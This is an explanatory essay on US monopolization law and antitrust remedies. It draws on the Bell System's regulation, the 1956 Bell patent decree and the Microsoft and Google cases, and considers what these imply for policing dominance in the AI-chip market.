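# Antitrust remedies against telecom and technology monopolies, and what they imply for the AI-chip market

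## Monopolization law and its remedies

US antitrust law is the set of statutes and court decisions that limit how firms may gain and use power over a market. It is an open question whether this law can constrain a firm that dominates the supply of AI chips, as Nvidia does. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* found no completed enforcement action in the AI hardware supply chain at the time of its survey, so the main evidence comes from older cases against telephone, computer and software companies. Those cases are mostly over, and economists have had time to measure the effects of some of the resulting orders.

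### What section 2 forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the foundation of federal antitrust law. Section 1 covers agreements between firms. Section 2 also covers firms acting alone, and makes it an offence to "monopolize" any part of interstate or foreign trade. Congress did not define "monopolize", so the courts had to. They still use the test from *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966), in which the U.S. Supreme Court required both monopoly power in a relevant market and the wilful acquisition or maintenance of that power, as opposed to growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

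Grinnell made sprinklers and plumbing supplies, and it controlled three companies that monitored customers' premises from central alarm stations. Wilfulness was easy to show because the companies had divided the country among themselves by written agreements beginning in 1906 and had bought some thirty competitors. The largest, American District Telegraph (ADT), also cut its basic rates where it met competition, raised them sharply in cities where it had none, and threatened to retaliate against firms considering entering the market.

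In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), a telephone case, the Supreme Court held that a firm may lawfully hold a monopoly and charge monopoly prices, and called this "an important element of the free-market system". The Court reasoned that the prospect of high profits, at least for a while, draws firms into risky investment, so punishing those profits would discourage innovation. A chip designer therefore does not break the law merely by charging many times its costs, and a plaintiff has to point to something the firm did to keep competitors out.

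Plaintiffs usually prove monopoly power by showing a large share of a market, so the outcome often depends on how the court defines that market. In the leading case, du Pont made most of the cellophane sold in the United States, but the U.S. Supreme Court (1956) defined the market as all products that consumers find "reasonably interchangeable" for the same purposes. That included all flexible packaging, and du Pont won. Economists have criticised this reasoning ever since, because a monopolist raises its price until some buyers start switching to other products. Substitution at the current price can therefore be a symptom of monopoly.

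*Grinnell* reached the opposite result. The Court rejected the defendants' argument that they competed with watchmen, local alarm bells and direct lines to the police. Many customers would accept only a central station, it said, partly because insurers gave much larger discounts for one. It put burglar and fire alarms in a single market because customers bought them in combination, and it treated that market as national although each station served a radius of about 25 miles. Under that definition, the three companies had over 87% of the business. A court in a chip case would face similar choices, such as whether the processors Google designs belong in the same market as Nvidia's. The OECD warns that last year's sales may be misleading in fast-moving industries and suggests that authorities look at shares of forward orders instead.

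### Foreclosure and the single-profit argument

Many of the firms that US authorities have sued were vertically integrated, meaning that they owned successive stages of supply. Suppose a company owns a quarry in a valley and the only railway out. A second quarry in the valley can reach builders in the city only by that railway. The railway is a bottleneck, a facility that rivals must use and cannot practically duplicate. If its owner refuses to carry the second quarry's stone, or carries it late and at a ruinous rate, it forecloses its rival, which may go out of business even if its stone is good.

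Economists of the Chicago school, whose ideas reshaped American antitrust from the 1970s, replied that the owner would gain nothing by shutting out the rival. Suppose builders will pay $100 a ton, digging costs either quarry $40, and hauling costs the railway $10. If the owner shuts the rival out and sells its own stone at $100, it makes $50 a ton. But it can make the same $50 by carrying the rival's stone and charging $60 for freight. If the rival can dig for $30 a ton, the owner makes more by letting it in, because it can charge $70 for freight and keep $60. The chain yields only one monopoly profit, and whoever owns the bottleneck can collect it there. On this view, an integrated monopolist that turns rivals away probably has an innocent reason, such as cost or quality, and a court that steps in is likely to make things worse.

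The arithmetic holds only while the owner is free to set the freight charge. If a regulator caps it at $15, carrying the rival's stone earns the railway $5 a ton, and competition between the two quarries pulls the city price down towards $55. The railway can restore the $100 price and the $50 profit by shutting the rival out. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, apply this logic to the old telephone monopoly. Regulators held down its local rates, which may have given it a reason to exclude competitors from the less regulated businesses of equipment and long-distance calls. Watzinger and Schnitzer call this debatable, since federal regulators were supposed to prevent such exclusion. But William Baxter, the Justice Department official who pressed the case to its end, believed that regulation creates incentives to monopolize that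 unregulated firms do not have.

The single-profit argument also assumes that the neighbouring product will not come to threaten the monopoly itself. If the second quarry sold enough stone, it might be able to pay for a road, and the railway would lose its control of haulage. The railway's owner then has a reason to hold the quarry back now, even if it loses freight income. Microsoft's behaviour in the 1990s fits this pattern. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025) that Microsoft closed off distribution channels for Netscape's browser and for Java, a programming technology, because it saw them as a future threat to its Windows operating system. Since no regulator caps the price of AI chips, a foreclosure case against a chip maker would more naturally rest on this second ground. The plaintiff would have to identify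 an adjoining product, perhaps software or networking gear, that could give rise to a rival to the chip itself.

Even profitable foreclosure is not always illegal. Some lower courts have required monopolists to share an "essential facility". The Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law* defines this as a necessary input that a competitor can neither get elsewhere nor reasonably duplicate. But the Supreme Court said in *Trinko* that it had never recognised an essential-facilities doctrine, and declined to do so then.

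### Tying

A monopolist can also shut out rivals through its terms of sale. In a tying arrangement, it sells one product only to customers who also buy a second. The International Salt Company, for instance, leased its patented salt-dispensing machines on the condition that users buy its salt, and the Supreme Court ruled the leases illegal in 1947.

To win such a case a plaintiff must ordinarily show that:

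- the seller is offering two separate products, which courts judge largely by whether buyers would want to get them from different suppliers;
- it makes the sale of one (the tying product) conditional on the purchase of the other (the tied product);
- it has enough market power over the tying product to force that choice on buyers;
- the arrangement affects a substantial amount of trade in the tied product.

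A discount for taking both products together is bundling, which is harder to attack because the buyer can still take one alone.

Parties to tying cases in computing often dispute whether the tied items are separate products. The OECD compares two cases. In the 1970s, plaintiffs accused IBM of tying memory to its processors and lost because the court thought the integrated design was technically superior. The European Commission later fined Microsoft €497 million for bundling a media player with Windows. One risk the OECD sees in AI hardware is that a firm dominant in one data-centre component will use that position to sell others.

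### What a court can order

The most drastic order is a breakup or divestiture, a structural remedy that changes who owns what. Its model is the Standard Oil case of 1911, in which the Supreme Court dissolved John D. Rockefeller's oil combination into separate companies. A conduct remedy leaves the firm whole but regulates its behaviour. It may ban exclusive contracts or require the firm to open an interface so that rivals' products work with its own. Compulsory licensing is a conduct remedy that gives rivals use of the patents or code they need. Once they have these, the court has less to supervise than it would under a rule about the firm's daily dealings.

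Judges can combine types of remedy. In *Grinnell* the Supreme Court upheld an order that the parent give up its stock in the three alarm companies, but thought this did not go far enough. ADT, one of the three, faced no other accredited station in 92 of its 115 cities. The Court called for some divestiture by ADT itself, and for limits on its five-year contracts and on its practice of keeping title to the equipment in customers' buildings. It also wanted competitors to be able to buy replacement parts, without which they could not take over existing customers.

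The remaining possibility is regulation by an agency that supervises prices and terms of access for as long as the monopoly lasts. Congress or a state must set up such an agency, because a court cannot. *Trinko* shows what regulators can do. A 1996 statute required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors, and in late 1999 those competitors complained that Verizon was leaving their orders unfilled. Federal and New York regulators opened investigations, made Verizon pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the competitors, and required weekly and even daily reports. By the following summer they had judged the problem solved. The Supreme Court contrasted this with what a judge could do, writing that forced sharing would turn courts into "central planners" of price and quantity, "a role for which they are ill suited".

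Courts disagree about what a remedy should achieve. In the Microsoft case of 2001, the federal appeals court in Washington, quoting Supreme Court precedent, named four aims: to free the market from the anticompetitive conduct, to end the illegal monopoly, to deny the defendant the fruits of its violation, and to leave no practices likely to produce a monopoly again. The trial judge who then took over the case thought that ending the monopoly was not a proper aim there, and in 2025 the District Court in the Google search case left the point undecided. The U.S. Department of Justice relied on all four aims when it argued for breaking up Google's advertising business. In *Defaulting to the Status Quo*, Miller and Sandrock attribute part of the difficulty to the Supreme Court, whose general statements on remedies they find "somewhat in conflict".

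A court needs more proof to order a breakup than to issue an injunction. To find a firm liable, it may infer that the firm's conduct was capable of contributing significantly to its monopoly. Before ordering structural relief, it needs what the appeals court called "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the monopoly. Google argued that plaintiffs therefore had to prove it would have lost its dominance but for the illegal contracts, and that they needed the same proof for almost any remedy beyond a ban on the contracts themselves. The District Court disagreed. It reasoned that nobody can reconstruct how a technology would have developed without the violation, and that requiring plaintiffs to do so would reward monopolists for acting early.

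Even so, judges have been cautious about breaking up monopolists. Watzinger and Schnitzer count only one breakup under section 2 in the last hundred years, that of the Bell telephone system in 1984. That count looks too strict, given the divestiture in *Grinnell*, but breakups are rare. In the latest refusal, in September 2026, a federal judge ordered Google to change its advertising system but left the company intact (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026). Google had unlawfully tied its ad exchange to the software publishers use to sell ad space. Montoya, a critic of the ruling, writes in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (2026) that instead of a divestiture, Google must interoperate with competing exchanges for six years and not discriminate against them during that time.

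### Consent decrees

Many government cases end in a consent decree that the two sides negotiate, rather than a contested remedy. The court enters the decree as a binding order, usually without any finding of guilt, and can punish violations as contempt. Congress passed the Tunney Act in 1974 because this bargaining happens in private. According to *Mocking the Public Interest* (2012), Congress worried that corruption might taint settlements that courts were routinely rubber-stamping. Judges must now decide whether a decree proposed by the Justice Department is in the public interest, and since a 2004 amendment they must weigh its effect on competition.

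According to the teaching materials of Applied Antitrust, the department files a complaint, the proposed decree, and a statement that explains the alleged violation and how the decree would cure it. It publishes the decree and the statement in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and takes public comments for at least 60 days, though most decrees draw none. The U.S. Code (2011) also requires newspaper notices on seven days over two weeks.

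A recent merger case suggests that Tunney Act review can do little. The department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks, another maker of networking equipment, and then settled. HPE agreed to license some of its newly acquired source code and to sell one of its own businesses, as MLex reported in *HPE-Juniper judge enters final judgment approving settlement with US DOJ* (2026). Several states objected to how the deal was reached, but the judge approved it in August 2026 despite violations of the disclosure rules. In *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026), the Daily Journal quoted legal experts who wondered whether the Act still had any practical effect. Kowarski, Eichelberger and May (2026), in *HPE settlement judge cites limited power to shape US DOJ antitrust settlements*, point to the underlying weakness, which is that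 a judge can reject a decree but cannot make the department continue the lawsuit. Rejecting a weak settlement may therefore leave no remedy at all.

A decree ends when its term expires or when a court terminates it. Older decrees often had no expiry date and bound companies for decades. Since 1979, the Justice Department has generally included a term, commonly ten years. Before the term expires, either side can ask the court to modify or terminate the decree because the facts or the law have changed.

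### Lawsuits and merger review

Plaintiffs sue under Section 2 after the conduct has occurred, and by the time they can prove exclusion, the rivals may be gone. The litigation then takes years, and the appeals court in the Microsoft case remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". The Justice Department sued the Bell System in 1974, and the breakup took effect in 1984. The department sued Google over search in October 2020 and obtained a remedies ruling in September 2025.

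Merger review happens earlier than a monopolization case and requires less proof. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. In *United States v. du Pont & Co.* (1957), du Pont owned a large block of shares in General Motors and supplied most of its automotive paints and fabrics. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a "reasonable probability" of restraint or monopoly is enough, so the government did not have to wait for a monopoly to form. Since 1976, firms planning large deals have had to notify the authorities and wait, usually thirty days at first, before closing. Delay therefore hurts the companies, whereas in a section 2 case it generally helps the defendant. If a deal fails, there is also no merged business to break up.

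But merger law applies only to acquisitions. It offers no remedy against a firm that became dominant through its own engineering. The OECD also notes that many of the investments now linking AI companies to their suppliers are too small to trigger a review.

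## The Bell System as a regulated monopoly, 1907–1949

The Bell telephone companies gained their first monopoly from patents and lost it after the patents expired. They regained most of it by acquiring competitors. From the 1910s, federal and state governments largely accepted the result and in return regulated the business. The parent company, American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), became a regulated monopoly that could remain the main supplier while public agencies controlled its rates and supervised its profits and its duty to serve.

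### How AT&T came to own the whole chain

The company that held Alexander Graham Bell's patents licensed local companies to build most of the early local exchanges, the switching offices that connect callers within a town. It leased telephones to these companies and took shares in them. In 1881 it bought control of the equipment maker Western Electric. According to Telephone Archive, Western Electric's founders, Gray and Barton, had incorporated it with money from the telegraph company Western Union. The Franklin Institute's *Case Files* recounts that AT&T began as the subsidiary that built long-distance lines. At the end of 1899, AT&T became the parent of the whole group, which formed its research arm, Bell Laboratories, in 1925.

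*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes a Bell System in which Bell Labs developed technology, Western Electric turned it into equipment, and the local operating companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric. The local exchanges were the bottleneck, because a telephone maker or long-distance carrier could reach most customers only through them.

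This structure did not protect Bell when its main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent companies started up, many in towns that Bell had never wired. *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum* (Pai, 2013) reports that by 1907 AT&T's share of telephones had fallen from 95% to 49%, and its return on investment from 46% under the patents to 8%. The number of telephones in the country rose from about 270,000 to six million.

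Bell at first refused to connect independents to its lines or sell them Western Electric equipment. Mueller (1997) argues in *Universal Service* that this apparent foreclosure hurt Bell more than its rivals. In 1901 Bell had exchanges in only about a third of the towns with 500 to 5,000 people, so refusing to connect cut its subscribers off from the independents' subscribers. It then began to connect independents that did not compete with it directly, if they used Western Electric telephones and only Bell's long-distance lines. Bell also moved against rival manufacturers. Conklin, in *When Western Electric Secretly Controlled Kellogg*, describes how AT&T's representatives secretly bought stock in a competing switchboard company from its founder while he was ill.

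### Vail's case for one system

Theodore Vail became president of AT&T in 1907 and campaigned under the slogan "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". He used "universal service" to mean a single network on which any subscriber could call any other, rather than a telephone in every home. At the time, many towns had two telephone companies with unconnected networks, and businesses often paid for both.

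Vail argued that two exchanges with different subscribers are never true substitutes, because a customer must either pay for both or be unable to call part of the town. Competition also duplicated wires and switchboards. Vail opposed making the companies connect, because a small company would then benefit from Bell's long subscriber list without having built it. He therefore favored monopoly, and accepted that a commission of experts had to control its rates and service.

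Buffalo supports his first point. The independent company there installed automatic switching and advertised lower rates, but it still lost customers to Bell, whose subscriber list was nearly three times as long. In nearby Jamestown, the same independent group had the longer list, and Bell lost ground.

His objection to interconnection was partly self-serving, but interconnection was also expensive. In 1914 a Los Angeles city engineer estimated that linking the two local systems would cost $400,000 to build and at least $500,000 a year to run, or about a third of both companies' annual revenues. Voters still backed compulsory interconnection the next year, by 63,194 to 14,921, but the city instead used the expiry of Bell's franchise to force a merger.

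The savings from ending duplication mostly did not reach customers. Mueller finds that mergers did not lower rates, and that companies wanted to merge largely so they could raise them. In Buffalo, the proposed tariff would have tripled one large business user's bill and capped calls on the cheapest shared residential lines. The main beneficiaries were medium-sized businesses that had been paying for two telephones.

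### The Kingsbury Commitment

AT&T's purchases of independents drew antitrust complaints, and some in Congress and the Post Office wanted the government to take over long-distance lines. On December 19, 1913, an AT&T vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, wrote to the Attorney General with an offer that headed off both threats. Under the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T promised to:

- sell its controlling stake in Western Union, which it had bought in 1909;
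- stop acquiring independent telephone companies that competed with it;
- let independent exchanges use its long-distance lines, under certain conditions.

President Wilson (1913), in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, found it "very gratifying" that AT&T had volunteered to adjust to competition. But AT&T kept its operating companies, its long-distance network and Western Electric, and the conditions on its third promise left it little practical value. The promise covered only calls between exchanges more than fifty miles apart, while 95% of calls were shorter. The independent had to build a line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay ten cents a call on top of the normal charge, and the rest of the call had to go over Bell's wires. Bell's subscribers could not call back. Mueller finds no evidence that any sizeable independent accepted these terms.

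The ban on acquisitions had more effect. It suspended hundreds of negotiations and, for a few years, preserved competition in 1,234 places where Bell faced a rival. The Justice Department then loosened the ban. History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted* dates the first reinterpretation to 1914 and a second to 1917, when the department let AT&T buy a competitor if it sold the same number of telephones to independents elsewhere. The companies traded territories, and each kept roughly as many telephones as before, but customers in each town lost their choice of company.

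Pai calls the Commitment a case of regulatory capture, in which a company steers the officials who are meant to control it. Mueller puts more weight on public demand. He points out that large independents were still in business and governments had the legal means to block the mergers, but city councils, chambers of commerce and voters usually wanted a single service. Mueller's account better explains why so few people objected. But the public had to choose between a merger and a divided network partly because AT&T had refused to connect with its direct competitors.

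In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which let telephone companies merge if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved. The commission, which then regulated railways and telephones at the federal level, approved 271 of 274 requests by 1934, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. Bell's share of telephones rose from 64% in 1921 to 83% in 1939, when it also had 98% of the long-distance wire.

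State commissions meanwhile kept newcomers out. In 1912 Ohio's commission rejected a company that wanted to serve the village of New Washington at lower rates, even though the village government supported the company. In the commission's view, customers who got bad service from an existing company should complain to the regulator.

### Who regulated what

The Interstate Commerce Commission had been responsible for interstate telephone rates since 1910 but had little money for the work. A congressional committee concluded in 1934 that federal regulation had been "nominal". The Communications Act of that year moved the job to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Carriers had to file their rates with the FCC, charge reasonable prices without discrimination, keep accounts in a prescribed form, and get permission before building new interstate lines or abandoning service.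 They also had to connect with other carriers on reasonable request.

The FCC's authority covered interstate and foreign calls. State commissions set the rates for calls within a state, which included most local service. Since the same telephone and the same wire carried both kinds of call, regulators had to divide the cost of the equipment between them. The Supreme Court had insisted on such a division in 1930, in *Smith v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co.*

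History of Computer Communications' *The FCC and AT&T Regulation* reports that early drafts of the Act required AT&T to get approval for dealings with its subsidiaries, including Western Electric, and to seek competitive bids for equipment. AT&T's president, Walter Gifford, called the bidding rule "revolutionary". Congress left these matters to later FCC investigations, so the Act regulated Western Electric, which sold telephone equipment, much less closely than AT&T, which bought it.

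### Rate-of-return regulation

Regulators could not simply look up the right price of a telephone call, because there was no competitive market to supply one. They worked out how much revenue the company needed and set rates to produce it:

**Allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)**

The rate base is the value of the plant that investors have paid for but not yet recovered through depreciation. The allowed return is a percentage meant to cover the company's cost of raising money from lenders and shareholders.

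For example, a telephone company that has spent $130 million on plant and recovered $30 million of it through depreciation has a rate base of $100 million. Each year it spends $30 million on operations and $5 million on taxes, and its plant depreciates by another $5 million. If the commission allows a 7% return on the rate base, or $7 million, the company may collect a total of $47 million a year. With 500,000 subscribers, that is $94 each.

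The allowed profit depends on the rate base. If the commission forgets to subtract the $30 million of past depreciation, it applies the 7% to $130 million and allows a profit of $9.1 million. Investors then earn 9.1% on the $100 million they still have invested, although the official rate is 7%.

#### The incentive to over-invest

The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described a subtler problem in 1962. Suppose the company in the example can raise money at 5% but is allowed to earn 7% on its plant. To expand an exchange, it can either hire operators for $900,000 a year or install a $10 million automatic switch that lasts twenty years. The switch costs $1 million a year ($500,000 in depreciation and $500,000 in financing), so the operators are cheaper.

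But the company earns nothing on operators, because the formula only reimburses their wages. On the switch it may collect a return of $700,000 a year, $200,000 more than it pays for the capital. It will therefore prefer the switch, and its customers will pay $1.2 million a year for work that operators could have done for $900,000.

In the general model, *r* is the cost of capital and *s* is the allowed return. The company keeps adding plant until the last dollar invested brings in only

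*r* − λ(*s* − *r*)/(1 − λ),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how tightly the profit limit binds. When *s* is above *r*, this is less than capital really costs, so the company uses too much of it. When the two are equal, the distortion disappears. If *s* is below *r*, the company would rather not invest at all, and service may suffer.

In practice, regulation weakens the effect. A commission can refuse to put wasteful plant in the rate base, and between rate reviews a company may keep what it saves by cutting costs. Time reported that FCC investigators found AT&T had earned 10.9% on its long-distance business over 22 years. Safe corporate bonds paid far less in that period. But shareholders expect higher returns than bondholders, and a high return shows only that AT&T had a motive to overbuild.

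#### Buying from an affiliate

The other weakness exists even when the allowed return equals the cost of capital. Suppose an affiliate like Western Electric made all the plant in the example and charged 25% too much for it. The overcharge moves money from the group's operating company to its factory, and the group spends no more on making the equipment. At fair prices, however, the rate base would have been $80 million instead of $100 million, and yearly depreciation $4 million instead of $5 million. Allowed revenue would have been $44.6 million, so customers pay an extra $2.4 million a year because of the overcharge.

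The local commission saw a genuine invoice that the operating company had paid. To find the overcharge, the commission would have needed either the manufacturer's costs, which state commissions had trouble getting, or a competing bid, which the Bell companies did not request.

### What the FCC found about Western Electric

Congress ordered an investigation of AT&T in 1935 and eventually gave the FCC $1.5 million for it. Paul Walker, the commissioner in charge, produced a 1,100-page proposed report in 1938. According to Time's *Faults Found*, Walker concluded that the Bell companies paid Western Electric unnecessarily high prices and that lowering those prices was the main way to reduce telephone bills. He thought rates could fall by 25% without reducing the company's net earnings.

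Walker also found that regulators had failed to deduct depreciation when they valued the rate base, the same mistake as in the example above. He blamed much of this on AT&T's structure. AT&T ran the system for profit as one business but faced regulators as separate companies. He wanted the FCC to regulate Western Electric directly as a utility.

Gifford replied that the inquiry had been "one-sided from start to finish". He had a point about procedure, because Walker had not let AT&T cross-examine witnesses or put its own evidence on the record. The 25% estimate therefore never faced a serious challenge. The structural finding, that Western Electric sold to customers its parent controlled and that no outside price limited what it charged, is easier to accept because it does not depend on a disputed calculation.

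The full commission softened the report before sending it to Congress in June 1939, and no legislation followed. The inquiry did bring some rate cuts. The FCC's *Fifth Annual Report* (1940) put the savings to subscribers at about $30 million, twenty times what Congress had spent on the inquiry. But the agency was using that figure to justify a request for more money, and some cuts might have come anyway as long-distance technology became cheaper.

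The same report shows how limited ordinary supervision was. The FCC had written detailed accounting rules but could not afford enough inspectors to check whether companies followed them. It had legal access to the books of manufacturing affiliates, yet often had to rely on companies' written answers to its questionnaires.

### What the public got for its money

Mueller disputes the long-standing claim by AT&T's defenders that the regulated monopoly brought the telephone to the whole country, and his figures are persuasive on geography. Competition had already driven the companies into small towns and farming areas by 1917, when there were exchanges in 19,550 places. The number of exchanges grew by only 3% in the next fifteen years. In 1920, 39% of farms had a telephone, against 30% of all households, and in Iowa the figure was 86%.

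Many more homes got telephones during the monopoly era, and about 92% of households had one shortly before the 1984 breakup. It is hard to tell how much of that growth was due to regulation, because incomes rose over the same decades.

The case for unified management is stronger for long-distance calls. In 1904 a leading independent operator admitted that the independents' service was confused. Some companies used copper wire and others mostly iron, and they disagreed about operating codes and the length of a call. Bell could impose one standard from end to end. It also kept improving the network. The FCC recorded work in 1938–39 on coaxial cable, which carries many calls at once, and on a new automatic switching system called crossbar.

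Bell Labs was the most impressive benefit of the Bell monopoly. Its researchers helped to found radio astronomy in 1932, invented the transistor in 1947 and developed information theory in 1948. By 1950 it employed 6,000 people, and Watzinger and colleagues estimate that its staff made up about 1% of the country's scientists and engineers. A regulated monopoly could afford this research because telephone rates covered the cost and no competitor could undercut them. A company that served the whole country could also expect to use discoveries that a smaller firm would have wasted.

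The FCC's investigation found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225 of the inventions. Walker accused AT&T of holding back improvements such as the modern handset, which combines mouthpiece and earpiece, to avoid writing off older equipment. Watzinger and colleagues offer a more innocent explanation, that broad basic research produces many results outside the telephone business. Both may be true, but the second does not explain the handset, which was a telephone product.

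Bell also seems to have been slow to adopt automatic switching. Independents in Buffalo and Los Angeles were using it by 1916, while Bell's Los Angeles system still relied on operators. The Averch-Johnson effect would have favoured the machines, so it probably does not explain all of Bell's choices.

Independent equipment makers fared worse. Western Electric eventually made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment, largely because the operating companies bought only from it. They also refused to connect telephones made by other manufacturers, a policy that led to long legal fights after 1949. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) describes the telephone monopoly as a bargain in which the company accepted duties of open access and interconnection, but before 1949 those duties did little for anyone who wanted to sell a competing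 telephone.

### Why the model was workable

Regulation kept the telephone system running for decades without a service scandal or a financial collapse. The regulators were short of staff, but several features of the business made their work easier.

Telephone technology changed slowly enough for regulators to keep their accounting current. An exchange or a cable lasted for decades, so a commission could spread its cost over many years and finish a rate hearing before the product became obsolete. The service was also simple to measure, because every call connected two points for a certain number of minutes. A regulator could compare prices, waiting times and faults from one year to the next.

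The network was domestic and fixed in the ground. AT&T could not move its Ohio exchanges abroad to escape an Ohio ruling, and their users lived under the same governments that set the rates. Finally, subscribers benefited from having a single supplier because each could reach all the others, which gave voters more reason to tolerate a regulated monopoly.

Most of these conditions applied much more to telephone service than to equipment manufacturing. Western Electric's products were varied and changed with Bell Labs' research, and their fair price was hard to judge without rival bids. Western Electric was the part of the Bell System that regulators controlled least and the part most like a chip maker, which matters for later proposals to regulate AI chips as a utility. In January 1949 the Justice Department tried a different approach and sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T.

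## The 1956 Bell patent decree

On January 14, 1949, the Justice Department sued to challenge AT&T's ownership of Western Electric, an arrangement FCC investigators had criticised a decade earlier. Seven years later the government settled for a decree that left the ownership in place and instead required Bell to license its patents. Because ownership did not change, economists have been able to use the decree to measure the effect of compulsory licensing alone.

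### What the government asked for

Holmes Baldridge, former chief counsel to the FCC inquiry, ran the Antitrust Division's general litigation in 1949. He later told Congress that the complaint against AT&T and Western Electric was largely his personal project, according to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* (which, despite its title, concerns Western Electric). The complaint charged the two companies with monopolizing the manufacture and sale of telephone equipment through exclusive supply contracts and patents. Bell had allegedly threatened telephone companies with infringement suits to make them take its licences, and had refused to let the telegraph industry use its basic vacuum tube patents.

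The department asked the court to:

- separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies;
- transfer Western Electric's half of Bell Labs to AT&T;
- end the exclusive contracts and make AT&T buy its equipment by competitive bidding;
- make Bell license its patents to all applicants at reasonable royalties.

AT&T denied the charges and had some evidence against the FCC investigators' view that Western Electric overcharged. California's regulators had just found that Western Electric's prices were 45% below the average of independent manufacturers. But the independents were shut out of most of the market and probably produced in small volumes, so their prices are a poor guide to what prices would have been under competition.

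### How AT&T kept Western Electric

Bell Labs had helped develop the Allies' radar in the Second World War, and afterwards AT&T built missiles and managed Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. In early 1952, with the Defense Department's support, the company got the lawsuit frozen on the ground that the Korean War effort required it. When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, AT&T began lobbying for outright dismissal.

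Watzinger and colleagues use the records of a later congressional inquiry to reconstruct what followed. Attorney General Herbert Brownell invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". In June 1954 the company submitted a list whose only major item was patent licensing. Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson wrote to Brownell that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". In December 1955 the Justice Department told AT&T it was ready to consider a decree of the kind the company had proposed.

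AT&T's investors seem to have expected a mild outcome well before then. By early 1954, its shares had returned about 11% more than those of other large companies, with a jump in March, when Brownell and Bell's managers discussed how to resolve the case. The share price barely changed in response to the decree.

A breakup faced obstacles besides the Defense Department. Stanley Barnes, the new head of the Antitrust Division, had inherited 144 active cases and wanted to settle as many as he could. He also believed that confining Bell to regulated business would be enough to prevent excessive prices. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* recounts that the FCC told the Justice Department it saw no need to separate Western Electric from Bell. The commissioners left out two warnings that an FCC lawyer, Bernard Strassburg, had drafted for that reply. He had written that the FCC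 did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would have made them, and that the agency's resources limited how well it could use its powers.

### What the decree ordered

A federal judge in New Jersey signed the consent decree on January 24, 1956, without hearing testimony or making any finding of fact or law. This suited AT&T because it left private plaintiffs seeking triple damages with no finding of guilt to rely on.

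Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents, 1.3% of all unexpired US patents, to any applicant free of charge. The free licences did not extend to General Electric, Westinghouse or the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which had been trading patent rights with Bell since 1932. Bell also had to license patents issued later, but could charge a reasonable royalty for them. Before the decree, it had charged royalties of 1% to 6% of a product's net selling price, with lower rates for companies that offered patents in exchange.

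The decree also confined Bell to telecommunications. AT&T could sell only communications services to the public at regulated rates, and Western Electric could make only the kinds of equipment that Bell companies used. Work for the government was exempt. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported that Western Electric would have to sell Westrex, a film-sound subsidiary with 1955 sales of $16 million. At the time, AT&T attached little importance to losing the right to enter the computer business.

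Some lesser terms of the decree addressed gaps in the old regime. Biunno (1981) summarised them in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc.*, a later dispute over the decree. Western Electric had to keep accounts showing the cost of making the equipment it sold to Bell companies, which state commissions had struggled to find out. Bell could not buy other telephone equipment makers without the court's permission. It also had to supply licensees with manufacturing drawings and specifications at a reasonable charge, because a patent alone often does not tell a manufacturer enough to make the product.

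AT&T had time to prepare for the decree. From the first half of 1955, its pending patent applications moved unusually slowly through the Patent Office, which suggests that the company was delaying them until after the cut-off date so that it could still collect royalties.

Antitrust officials called the decree a "major victory", but a House subcommittee investigated it and concluded in 1959 that it was "devoid of merit" because Western Electric remained the Bell System's exclusive supplier. Barnes had foreseen this problem in May 1954, when he described liberal patent licensing as "only good window dressing" because Western Electric's position was already too strong for competitors to catch up.

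### What happened when the patents became free

To test Barnes's prediction, Watzinger and colleagues used patent citations to measure follow-on innovation, meaning new inventions that build on earlier ones. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on even if those are free to use, so citations to Bell's patents could still be used to measure follow-on innovation after the decree.

They compared each Bell patent with other companies' patents that appeared in the same year, belonged to the same technology class, and had the same number of citations before the suit. The main sample included only Bell patents from before 1949, in case the lawsuit had changed what Bell chose to patent. They found 70,180 comparison patents for 4,533 Bell patents. Citations to the two groups followed almost the same path until 1954, which makes it more plausible that they would have continued on the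 same path without the decree.

Inventors cite patents less as the patents age, so citations to both the Bell patents and the comparison patents fell. In the 2017 working paper, the average comparison patent received 0.183 citations a year from other companies in 1949–54 and 0.119 in 1955–60, a drop of 0.064. The average Bell patent fell from 0.179 to 0.135. With the same drop as the comparison patents, it would have received 0.115 a year, so it received 0.020 more than expected, an increase of about 17%. Across all 7,820 Bell patents, that is roughly 940 extra citations by 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

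Citations from start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, while those from older and larger companies rose by about 6%, which was not statistically significant. Small inventors may have gained most because they had few patents to trade, and Bell had preferred licensees that could offer them.

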